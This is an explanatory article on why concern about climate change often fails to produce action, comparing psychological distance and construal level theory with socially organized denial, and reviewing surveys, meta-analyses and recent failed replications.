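# Psychological distance and socially organized denial: what climate research shows and whether it carries over to AI catastrophe

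## What are psychological distance and socially organized denial?

Psychological distance and socially organized denial are two explanations for why people who accept that climate change is a serious threat often do little about it. Psychological distance, a concept from social psychology, is the sense that a threat is far off in time or place, unlikely, or going to hurt other people. On this explanation, people put more immediate concerns first. Socially organized denial, a concept from sociology, occurs when people know the facts but the habits of their community keep those facts out of conversation and daily life. Psychological distance grew out of research on decision-making, and socially organized denial grew out of research on public reactions to atrocities. Researchers later applied both to climate change.

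### Concern without much action

*The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026), by Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports that three in four adults worldwide see climate change as a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, the highest share the foundation's global poll has recorded. In the United States, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by two research centers on climate communication, one at Yale and one at George Mason University, found that 66% of adults were at least somewhat worried about global warming in April 2026, yet 69% said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Among registered voters in the same survey, 10% had contacted a government official in the past year to urge action, and 2% were taking part in a campaign. Some of these voters seem to recognize the gap between their concern and their actions, as 42% said they personally should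 do more.

The 2% figure probably overstates the gap, though much still needs explaining. People who are only somewhat worried may be doing about as much as mild worry warrants, and 58% of the voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports action.

Much early research explained it by a lack of information, on the view that people would act if they knew. In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), the sociologist Kari Norgaard calls this the information-deficit model, a name she takes from the geographer Harriet Bulkeley. Norgaard cites evidence for the model from a 2001 survey of fifteen countries, in which only 15% of Americans correctly identified burning fossil fuels as the main cause of global warming.

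Her main objection is that the model does not explain the people at the center of the puzzle, who know and believe the science and say they are worried. She adds that citizens need to know only a few facts (greenhouse gases cause most of the warming, and fossil fuels are the largest source of carbon dioxide), so widespread ignorance of them would need explaining. She also notes that between 1989 and 2001, while the scientific consensus grew, the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" fell from 40% to under 10%. This is the weakest of the three arguments, since many things besides climate science affect public worry, but it does show that concern need not follow the evidence.

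Knowledge still matters, because a voter who has never heard that coal warms the planet will not campaign against coal for that reason. But it is not enough. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body, also concluded from research on risk and behaviour that knowing the causes, impacts and possible solutions does not necessarily lead people to adapt.

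### Four kinds of distance

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Trope and Liberman measure an event's distance from a single point, the self in the here and now, along four dimensions.

- Temporal distance is about when. A metre of sea-level rise feels remote to somebody who pictures it in the year 2100.
- Spatial distance is about where. The ice is melting in Greenland, not at the end of the street.
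- Social distance is about to whom. The failed harvest belongs to strangers, or to people whose lives look nothing like one's own.
- Hypothetical distance is about whether. The flood may never come, or the forecast may be wrong.

Real threats tend to combine these dimensions. In the April 2026 survey, 68% of Americans expected global warming to do at least moderate harm to future generations and 62% expected it for people in developing countries, but only 45% expected it for themselves. People in developing countries are far away in space and, for most Americans, socially distant too, so researchers cannot tell which dimension influenced the answer.

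A feeling of distance is not always a mistake, either. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012), the first systematic study of all four dimensions of distance from climate change, notes that people who expect poorer countries to suffer more may be right.

Psychological distance is a concept from construal level theory, which holds that greater distance makes people think more abstractly and that this changes their judgments and choices. The theory does not clearly imply that a nearer threat will produce more action, although many readers think it does. Spence and colleagues derive two conflicting expectations from it. Distance should help people act on their core values, because abstract thinking makes those values more prominent, but closeness should help them act at all, because specific goals and visible consequences are easier to work with.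 The popular advice to communicators relies only on the second expectation. It recommends proximising, which means presenting the threat as nearer in time, place, social relation or likelihood in order to change attitudes or behaviour.

### Three kinds of denial

The vocabulary of denial comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In *States of Denial* (2001), he asked what people do with their knowledge of others' suffering and sorted denials by what the person denies.

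Literal denial is rejecting the fact, such as by claiming that there was no massacre or that the planet is not warming. Interpretive denial is accepting that something happened but giving it a different meaning, as when officials call dead civilians "collateral damage". A climate example would be someone who agrees that winters have grown milder but attributes this to a natural cycle. (This could also count as literal denial, if the fact at issue is the cause and not the warming.) Implicatory denial is accepting both the fact and its usual meaning but avoiding the psychological, political or moral consequences that would normally follow. Cohen lists typical phrases such as "What can an ordinary person do?" and "Someone else will deal with it."

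Cohen treats such phrases as rationalization only when a person knows what can and should be done, has the means to do it and runs no risk. Otherwise the phrases may be true. It can be stupid to try to stop a mugging, and there may be nothing that a newspaper reader in London can do about death squads in Colombia. Inaction on climate change is not by itself denial, because this condition is hard to meet when one household's emissions hardly alter the outcome and the value of one person's political effort is uncertain.

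Norgaard combined Cohen's categories with the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel's work on how groups teach their members what to notice. The MIT Press Reader's *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* summarizes Zerubavel's central idea that people first learn from those around them what to ignore, and only later come to see it as naturally irrelevant. Norgaard calls denial socially organized when people ignore information in response to social circumstances and do so through their interactions with one another. Norms of attention are the shared rules about what is normal to think about and discuss.

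Socially organized denial is mostly implicatory denial. In the Norwegian town where she did her fieldwork, Norgaard met almost nobody who dismissed global warming, but many people who accepted it and lived as though they had not heard of it. Interpretive denial contributes through stock stories that make the facts easier to live with. Literal denial, which climate sceptics practise, is largely a separate subject. In a later essay, *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017) calls the implicatory kind the more pervasive problem. Nobody has to enforce socially organized denial. Cohen writes of "unwritten agreements about what can be publicly remembered and acknowledged", which he distinguishes from both private self-deception and the official lies of governments.

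Norgaard uses "denial" in a gentler sense than the accusation the word suggests. In her account, people look away because the information disturbs them, not because they don't care.

### Where the two accounts part

In the distance account, the barrier is how an individual pictures the threat, while in the denial account it is what a group treats as normal to notice and discuss. Two neighbours can differ in how far away climate change feels to them, but the whole town shares a norm about what to pay attention to, and that norm would put pressure on even a newcomer who felt the threat keenly. The remedy for distance is therefore a more vivid and local message, while the remedy for denial is a change in what people talk about.

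The psychological and sociological accounts overlap. Norgaard lists the sense that the future is vague and distant among the town's norms of attention. If she is right, communities help produce the feeling of distance, so a survey in which people describe climate change as distant is not evidence for the psychological account over the sociological one.

The difference is easier to see in an invented case, that of a woman who rents out skis in a mountain town. It is late December, the slopes are brown, and the only open run is made of artificial snow. She already accepts that fossil fuels are warming the climate but has so far done nothing about it.

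On the distance account, she did nothing because she pictured climate change as harming low-lying islands, some time after 2050, and people she will never meet, and only if the models are right. The bare slope removes most of that distance, because the damage is local, is happening this month, and affects her income. Hypothetical distance may shrink less, since she has seen bad winters before and one more does not prove a trend. If distance held her back, she should now worry more and do more, perhaps by writing to her representative or backing a carbon tax. A neighbour who teaches at the school and has lost nothing should change less.

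Construal level theory supports a more cautious claim. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) states that concrete information, such as costs and benefits, has more influence on decisions when an issue feels near. The woman may therefore price a snow cannon or start renting out bicycles without thinking about emissions.

On the denial account, she has always had a vivid picture of the threat. Her response depends on how the town treats the bare slope. People remark on the odd weather, shake their heads and ask when the lifts will open. Nobody mentions oil at the parents' evening, and she would feel she was spoiling the mood if she did. A visible threat would therefore change little by itself. It could even make people avoid the subject more, because it now affects their livelihood as well as their conscience. She would begin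 to act once the subject became ordinary to discuss, for example because the ski club put it on the agenda.

If the winter passes and she does nothing, that counts against the simple version of the distance account, but it does not establish denial. She may have no time or money to spare, or she may reasonably doubt that anything her town does will matter. Norgaard concedes that she cannot prove that denial caused the inaction she saw. To support the denial account, a researcher has to find the norm itself in the topics people drop, the awkwardness when an outsider raises them, and the silence among people who worry in private.

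Polls provide weak evidence of such silence. Lloyd's Register Foundation compared people's own concern with the concern they attributed to their fellow citizens, and in ten countries the gap exceeded 30 percentage points. The Yale and George Mason centers found that 61% of US adults in November 2025 underestimated how many Americans were worried. People who never hear their neighbours mention a subject could easily conclude that the neighbours do not care. But this may be just a factual error about other people, which would be much shallower than denial because a pollster could correct it with a single number.

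### Correlations, experiments and effect sizes

Norgaard's evidence comes from interviews and observation, whereas research on distance is mostly quantitative. That research uses two designs, which support different conclusions. Of the 84 studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured people's sense of distance at one point in time and 51 tried to change it.

A survey can show that people who feel closer to climate change also do more about it, but not why. Feeling closer may lead people to act, joining a campaign may make the threat seem nearer because members hear about it every week, or political outlook may produce both. An experiment can test the first explanation by randomly assigning people to read, for example, about floods in their own region or floods abroad. If the groups then behave differently, the difference can be attributed to what they read.

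Surveys and experiments can give different results. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of Australians, with 217 and 216 respondents, and an experiment with 319 participants. Overall, people who felt closer to climate change reported more environmental engagement, although the pattern differed between the two surveys. Manipulating distance in the experiment did not increase behaviour such as donating.

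A result like that is evidence against the distance account only if the participants actually felt closer to climate change. Researchers can test this with a manipulation check, in which they ask how near climate change feels after the text about local floods and compare the groups. If the groups do not differ, the text did not make climate change feel closer, so the experiment has not tested whether closeness changes behaviour. If they do differ and behaviour does not change, the result counts against the account. Even when the check succeeds, a text about local floods may also be more frightening, and fear could explain any change in behaviour.

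Researchers state the size of such differences as an effect size d (after the statistician Jacob Cohen, not the sociologist), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. Suppose that readers of the local story rate the closeness of climate change at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, readers of the foreign story rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

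d = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.4.

If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the local story will feel closer than a randomly chosen reader of the foreign one about 61 times in 100. With no effect, the figure would be 50, and with a d of 0.1 it would be 53.

An experiment's effect on behaviour is also smaller than its effect on felt distance. Suppose felt closeness and action correlate at 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and assume generously that closeness causes all of that correlation. A manipulation that shifts closeness by 0.4 standard deviations should then shift action by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations. An experimenter needs roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. An experiment with 319 participants in total would usually miss it, even if the manipulation worked.

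## How is distance supposed to change thinking, and does the effect replicate?

According to construal level theory, distance affects behaviour by making people think more abstractly, which leads them to give more weight to values and purposes and less to practical details and drawbacks. Hundreds of experiments have tested the theory since 1998, and most supported it. But two large projects recently tried to reproduce its findings and mostly failed.

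### From distance to abstraction to choice

Construal level is how abstractly someone pictures a thing. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) give the example of a slice of pie, which someone can picture at a low level as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or at a high level as a dessert. The abstract picture keeps the features that matter for the person's goals and leaves out the particulars.

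The theory links abstraction to distance because abstract descriptions hold in more circumstances. A request to play a CD only works in times and places that have CDs, but a request for some music works almost anywhere. People thinking about a remote time or place know few of the details and could not rely on them anyway, so it makes sense for them to think in general terms. Trope and Liberman expect the same of all four dimensions of distance.

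In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, who ran the larger of the two replication projects, illustrate the idea with a friend's wedding. If the idea is right, a guest will picture well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love when the wedding is a year away, but will be thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony the day before.

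Abstraction should then change how people weigh desirability (how good the result would be) against feasibility (how easy it is to get). The theory treats desirability as a high-level feature and feasibility as a low-level one, so desirability should count for more at a distance. Soderberg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope asked people how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. The campaigns were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead, and either especially desirable or especially feasible. When campaigns were unlikely to go ahead, people were more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the feasible ones than when campaigns were likely.

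### Why a nearer threat need not lead to more action

If climate change works like the promotional campaigns, making it feel closer should change which actions appeal to people, and it could make some of them less appealing. The theory is verbal, but a simple formula shows the point. Suppose that a person rates an action's desirability D and its feasibility F out of ten, and that

appeal = w × D + (1 − w) × F,

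where w is the weight on desirability and grows with distance. Let w be 0.7 when the matter feels distant and 0.4 when it feels near. Campaigning for a national coal phase-out might score 9 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, which gives it an appeal of 7.2 at a distance and only 5.4 close up. Turning down the thermostat might score 4 and 8, so its appeal rises from 5.2 to 6.4.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Under this formula, closeness makes an action more appealing only if the action is more feasible than desirable. Political action on climate change is often more desirable than feasible, since it could achieve a lot but is hard to carry out. A communicator following the theory might therefore describe the threat as distant when asking for support for an ambitious law, and as close when asking people to insulate their lofts.

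It is also unclear whether the distance of the choice or the distance of its consequences matters. The experiment on promotional campaigns made the thing people were choosing more distant. With climate change, the worst damage may be eighty years away while the vote on a carbon tax is next Tuesday. Proximising makes the damage feel closer, but it is not obvious that it changes how distant the vote feels.

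In construal level theory, distance affects choices by making people think more abstractly. A nearby threat may also frighten people into acting, but fear is not part of the theory. An experiment in which frightened people did more would therefore support the popular advice to communicators, but not the theory.

### How the original experiments measured abstraction

Researchers most often measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of times they pick the more abstract description.

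In an experiment published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions than the tomorrow group, with an effect size that Calderon and colleagues calculate as d = 0.92. At that size, a random member of the next-year group would choose more abstract descriptions than a random member of the tomorrow group about 74 times in 100.

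Fujita and colleagues ran a similar test of spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York (under 3 miles away) or just outside Los Angeles (over 3,000 miles away). The students then chose descriptions for 13 activities, and those who imagined Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

Both experiments were too small to estimate the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66 for time and from 0.06 to 1.03 for place, so the true effect could have been very small or very large.

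### Many positive results from small samples

The case for the theory looked much stronger once the studies were pooled. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses, one on abstraction itself and one on its consequences for judgment and behaviour, and found a medium-sized effect in both. The effect held up across years, settings and researchers, which counts against the suspicion that only the theory's founders could produce it.

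A meta-analysis can still mislead if it misses experiments that found no effect. Soderberg and colleagues also searched for unpublished studies and corrected their estimate for missing ones. According to Calderon and colleagues, the lower bound of the corrected interval for the effect on abstraction was still 0.23, well above zero.

The small size of the experiments is the bigger worry. Calderon and colleagues found that the typical experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, and that the median experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was d = 0.68 or larger. With 35 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.48 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects from experiments of that size will be around 0.5 or larger even when the true effect is 0.1. Pooling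 those results makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the exaggeration.

In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data with a newer correction for publication bias and estimated a near-zero effect of distance on abstraction. They also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments with so little statistical power should produce, which is hard to explain unless researchers or journals were selecting favourable results.

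The near-zero estimate is less secure. Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many statistical models, including some that assume there is no effect. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that this method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about how large a real effect would be and again through the weight it gives to the no-effect models. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust the medium-sized average, but it is not enough to conclude that distance has no effect.

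The few attempts to repeat individual experiments gave mixed results. In 2020, Calderon and three co-authors reran experiments on likelihood that Wakslak and colleagues published in 2006, and did not reproduce the original effect. In 2021, Sánchez and colleagues found effects in the predicted direction, but much smaller than the originals. McCarthy and colleagues, in *Psychological Distance and Impression Formation*, tested whether the words "warm" and "cold" shape people's impressions of a stranger more when the information is distant. Their evidence favoured the theory overall, but the effect was small.

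### The test in 78 laboratories

In April 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a registered report, a study whose plan the journal reviews before the researchers collect data. Seventy-eight laboratories contributed 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions, enough to detect small effects. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each dimension of distance, and all four used the Behavior Identification Form.

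The experiments on time closely followed Liberman and Trope's, and those on place closely followed Fujita's. Both used materials from the original researchers. Each laboratory substituted its own cities, so participants in Gothenburg imagined an apartment just outside Gothenburg or one just outside Kiruna, over 1,200 km away.

The team found no suitable experiment to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so it built new ones on the same pattern. In the social experiment, participants imagined someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares her background and interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and has little in common with her. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if they got a job they had applied for, and who put their chances at 95% or 5%.

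The manipulation checks in the table measure how much more distant the far version felt than the near one. A positive effect on abstraction is in the direction the theory predicts.

| Dimension | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | Manipulation check (d) | Effect on abstraction (d, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | Own city; a distant city | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
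| Social relation | A similar person; a dissimilar one | none | 1.58 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | none | 1.98 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Of the four kinds of distance, only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and that effect was 9% as large as the original. People who imagined next year chose abstract descriptions 0.32 more times out of 19, on average, than people who imagined tomorrow. Place and likelihood had no detectable effect. The intervals for all four kinds of distance lie below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

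Changing how distant an event felt barely changed scores on the form, and it is unlikely that this was because the manipulation failed or the form was too insensitive. The manipulation checks showed that "next year" did feel further away than "tomorrow". In a pretest, when Calderon and colleagues directly told people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, scores on the form shifted by d = 1.42. They had tried five measures of abstraction on computers, and only this one worked as intended, which gives some reason to doubt experiments that used the other four.

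The social effect was significant, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Before the data came in, a reviewer had warned that the abstract descriptions on the form might sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people who compared the pairs did rate the abstract versions as more positive, by d = 0.75. For example, "securing the house" sounds responsible, while "putting a key in the lock" sounds neutral. Participants seem to have picked flattering descriptions for the person who resembled them. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect fell to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07.

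The same adjustment raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and moved its interval further from zero (0.06 to 0.19). This is the best result for the theory in the project, but it is fragile. Only five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. If people had a general tendency to think abstractly about the future, the effect should not vary so much between activities such as locking a door and painting a room.

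### A random sample of the literature

Calderon and colleagues repeated only two published experiments, which may not have been representative. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a conference in Budapest in June 2025, randomly selected 20 published studies of the theory and reran each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10 (about d = 0.2).

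The audit's samples averaged about 326 people. In a simple comparison of two groups, a sample that size would detect an effect of about 0.3 most of the time but would usually miss an effect of 0.1. The 19 failures therefore mean that the medium-sized effects of the 2015 meta-analysis are not typical, because these samples would have detected most effects that large. Some of the 19 effects could still be real but too small for the samples to detect reliably.

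The audit covered many studies with moderate precision, while the multilab project covered one questionnaire with great precision. Both suggest that the average effect is between zero and small.

### The replies of 2026

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary published in the same journal as the multilab project, is the most detailed defence of the theory. It lists faults in the project: many inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, translations that lost the intended meaning, and manipulations that were weak, confusing or mixed up with how positive the answers sounded. These complaints are reasonable for a study across 78 laboratories and 15 languages, and several can be checked against the project's own data.

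About 17% of participants could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero, and the other results hardly changed. If inattention had been hiding a large effect, excluding these participants should have revealed it.

Bad translations are unlikely to explain the drop from 0.92 to 0.08. They would weaken the effect in some languages and leave it intact in others, but Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that effects differed by country or language, and results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. Some individual translations could still have been flawed.

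The complaint that the manipulations were weak is more convincing for likelihood than for time. The instructions about time were nearly the same as those of 1998, so if "tomorrow" and "next year" are too weak now, they were probably too weak then. The likelihood experiment was new, and someone busy imagining a friend's boxes and furniture may well stop thinking about whether the friend will get the job.

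The commentary is also right that the manipulation checks did not test the manipulations as participants experienced them. Calderon and colleagues showed each participant a manipulation from an experiment that the participant had *not* taken part in and asked how close or distant it felt, so that earlier answers would not influence the ratings. The checks therefore show only that people find next year more distant than tomorrow when asked about it. People imagining themselves painting a room next year may not have felt that distance at all. However, laboratories with stronger manipulation checks did not find larger effects on abstraction, which counts against this as an explanation for the results.

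The critics also reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of time on abstraction. They cite other recent preregistered studies with adequate samples that support the theory. The multilab project found an effect of time too, so the dispute over time is mostly about the size of the effect. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a modified version of the form may produce larger and more reliable effects, citing 2023 work by Nguyen and colleagues. The theory is harder to defend for place, social relation and likelihood.

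*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it mainly discusses what should happen to a theory after a result like this. It recommends openly revising the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure. That is sensible as long as it is clear enough what would count against the theory.

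The economist Stefan Trautmann doubted that the effect of distance on thinking replicates. In *Distance from a distance* (2019), he tried to reproduce a related finding by Maglio and colleagues, that people who already have something distant in mind become less sensitive to further distance. If so, a 2.2 km taxi ride should seem shorter, and so cheaper, in a faraway city. Students in Tilburg guessed that such a ride would cost €9.28 in Tilburg and €10.59 in Groningen, 270 km away, and a second sample guessed €9.59 and €10.21. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were the opposite of what was predicted, even though the students clearly knew Tilburg better and thought about it more often.

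Trautmann partly blames the theory's vagueness. Maglio and colleagues had also asked people to choose between an 80% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $200. They counted the $200 gamble as more distant because winning it is unlikely. But the same gamble gives an 80% chance of winning nothing, and that outcome would be near. Unless the theory specifies which outcome sets the distance, a researcher can fit the theory to either result.

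This problem is worse for real threats, which are near in some ways and far in others. A flood may be almost certain but fifty years away. The theory treats the four dimensions as versions of one underlying distance, which would allow them to be added up, but that assumption is also in question. *Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance*, a preprint that re-examines a 2007 study by Bar-Anan and colleagues, reports in its title that only time behaved like physical distance.

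### What could survive without abstraction

The failed replications tested whether distance makes thought more abstract. They do not show that felt distance is irrelevant to what people do. No participant in the multilab project faced a threat or had to decide whether to act on one.

These findings make it very unlikely that abstraction is the reason distance matters. Even if abstraction and some behaviour correlate at 0.3, and the whole correlation comes from abstraction causing the behaviour, the adjusted effect of time on abstraction, 0.12, would shift the behaviour by only 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 standard deviations. A researcher would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Any effect of distance in an experiment with a few hundred people must therefore work through something other than abstraction, or be a fluke.

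Calderon and colleagues similarly ask how such a small effect on abstraction could account for the large consequences for judgment and behaviour that the literature reports, and encourage researchers to look for explanations that do not need the theory. Some of those consequences are probably exaggerated for the same reasons as the effect on abstraction. Others may be real but have simpler causes. People care less about harms that come later, and they worry more about their own children than about strangers. Someone with a 5% chance of being flooded also has less reason to buy sandbags than someone with a 95% chance, however abstractly either of them thinks about flooding.

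The multilab project compared tomorrow with next year, but people who picture climate change as distant may be thinking of 2080. Soderberg and colleagues found that the effect of time depended on how far apart the two times were, so a gap of decades might produce more abstraction than a gap of one year. The new experiments cannot rule this out, though the older experiments that suggest it have all the weaknesses of small samples.

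Nearness and concreteness are separate, though advice to make climate change local often assumes that a local story will automatically be concrete. Asking people to think concretely changed their answers on the form far more than any change in distance did. A writer who wants readers to picture the details can describe them as easily for a flood in Bangladesh as for one down the road.

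## Do people see climate change as distant, and do those who do act less?

In most opinion polls, people say that climate change is already happening and is already a problem in their own country, but many expect it to hurt other people more than themselves. People who see climate change as distant are often less willing to act on it, though some studies find no such link and a few find the reverse. Scepticism and politics could account for much of the link.

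### What the questionnaires ask

Many later surveys borrowed their questions from Spence and colleagues. In early 2010, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 1,822 people across Britain whether they agreed with these statements about place and social relation:

| Dimension | Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "My local area is likely to be affected by climate change" | 52.6% | 30% |
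| Place | "Climate change will mostly affect areas that are far away from here" | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Social relation | "Climate change is likely to have a big impact on people like me" | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| Social relation | "Climate change will mostly affect developing countries" | 45.8% | 36.1% |

To measure distance in time, the interviewers asked when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change, and 41% said it already was. To measure perceived likelihood, they used statements such as "The seriousness of climate change is exaggerated", which 40% agreed with.

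The word "mostly" in the statement that climate change will mostly affect places far away can lead the scale to misclassify people. A fruit grower in Kent who expects drought to ruin her orchard, but expects even worse in Bangladesh, should agree with the statement, and the scale then counts her as someone who finds climate change distant. Her neighbour, who thinks it will do little harm anywhere, can disagree and be counted as someone who finds it close.

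Keller and colleagues describe a similar problem. Climate change feels close to someone who expects it to cause harm everywhere, but that person cannot agree with a statement that its effects are felt mostly at home. The researchers found ambiguous wording of this kind in five studies.

Spence and colleagues asked about near and far places separately for this reason. People who expected developing countries to suffer most were no more or less likely than others to expect a big impact on people like themselves (a correlation of −0.006).

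Asking whether global warming harms everyone about equally does not solve the problem. In a 2023 survey by the Yale and George Mason centers, 40% of Americans said it does, including 39% of conservative Republicans. The centers warn that many in that group may have meant that it harms nobody.

The same people can appear to see climate change as close or distant depending on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues used two measures with their Australian respondents. On a set of statements based on the British ones, respondents saw climate change as close. On sliding scales, they saw it as close in time and likelihood but distant in place and social relation.

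### What an average hides

More than half of the 25 questionnaire studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed combined several dimensions into one score. Suppose three people rate how distant climate change feels, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very far):

| | Time | Place | Social relation | Likelihood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Omar | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Jen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

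Ruth is certain that climate change is harming people now, in countries she has never visited. Omar doubts that it will happen, but if it does, he expects it to flood his own street in fifty years. Jen has no strong views. All three have the same average score for psychological distance. If certainty makes people act, that average won't show that Ruth is more likely to act than Omar.

People can see climate change as distant in one way and close in another. Construal level theory expects the four dimensions of psychological distance to rise and fall together, but British pupils aged 10 to 12, in questions they wrote for a panel of experts, placed today's effects further away than future ones. In a survey of 524 American engineering students, respondents thought they would be the last to suffer. If someone thinks the damage is happening now but elsewhere, or will happen nearby but later, averaging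 their answers across the dimensions will tend to give a score near the middle.

Keller and colleagues suggest adding the scores instead of averaging them, to keep the information about closeness. This would not help, because a sum of four scores is four times their average, and Ruth, Omar and Jen would all score 12. They also make a better suggestion, which is to score expected harm nearby and far away separately, as a few studies have done. The fruit grower would then score high on both and her neighbour low on both.

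### What the polls show

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* that in 12 of the polls, consistent majorities thought climate change was already happening in their country and local area, or would be within a few years.

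The psychologist Ben Newell notes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that in 1997 almost half of American respondents already thought climate change was under way. This belief is therefore not just a response to recent heatwaves.

The share of people who say climate change affects them depends heavily on the question. In one poll that Reynolds cites, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was having an impact on their everyday life. In a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. Respondents could count a hot summer or a higher food bill as an impact on everyday life, but might reserve "significantly" for something like a flooded kitchen.

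The newest American polls fit the review's conclusion less well. In April 2026, the Yale and George Mason centers found that 47% of Americans thought global warming was harming people in the United States "right now", and 46% said they had personally experienced its effects. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 47% expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime and 46% did not. About half of Americans therefore see climate change as close, so neither closeness nor distance is the consensus view.

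People in poorer and more exposed places tend to see climate change as closer. Keller and colleagues found that farmers in Ghana, residents of Peru, farmers in Puerto Rico and policy influencers in Malawi, Zimbabwe and Botswana all saw serious effects nearby. People sampled in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Israel saw climate change as more distant, or saw the risk as greater elsewhere. An exception was a sample of 350 Iranian farmers, who described the effects as quite distant. Several of these samples were small (only 40 policy influencers) or recruited for convenience, and the studies asked different questions, so they cannot show how large the difference between countries is.

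If people see climate change as less distant than campaigners assume, the assumption could do some harm. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth that the public sees it as distant might be one reason people underestimate how much others care. Newell adds that people who believe everyone else sees a problem as one for the future may wonder why they should act now. Neither cites a direct test, but both claims are plausible given how often people misjudge their fellow citizens' concern.

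### Real, current and worse for someone else

The YouGov poll asked Americans how much harm climate change would do over the next 50 years. Sixteen percent expected a large amount of harm to themselves, compared with 21% for their local community, 34% for the United States and 41% for the world. The Yale and George Mason centers, which also counted moderate harm, found higher numbers but a similar pattern, with 45% expecting harm to themselves, 49% to their family, 51% to their community and 58% to people in the United States.

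Part of this slope is simple logic, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who gets hurt. A person who thinks climate change will seriously harm a third of Americans should say that it will harm people in the United States, and may well say that it probably won't harm her.

Studies that ask people to rate their own risk against other people's partly avoid this problem. Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring (2026), in *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, combined 83 such comparisons, with 70,337 participants from 17 countries. In 81 of them, people rated their own risk lower than other people's, and the average difference was d = −0.54 (95% interval −0.68 to −0.39). The gap was larger when people compared themselves with their compatriots or all of humanity than with specific others, such as neighbours.

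University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* reports that 65% of participants rated their own risk as lower than other people's. This figure may have been calculated from the effect size rather than by counting people, since d = 0.54 converts to about 65% with the bell-curve method used earlier for felt closeness. The two exceptions were studies of farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already affected directly.

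Bergquist and colleagues call the pattern a widespread misperception, but their data don't establish that, because the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk, as Bergquist himself says. A Swede who thinks climate change threatens humanity in general more than it threatens her is probably right, and the gap between these two perceived risks was indeed larger in low-risk regions such as Europe.

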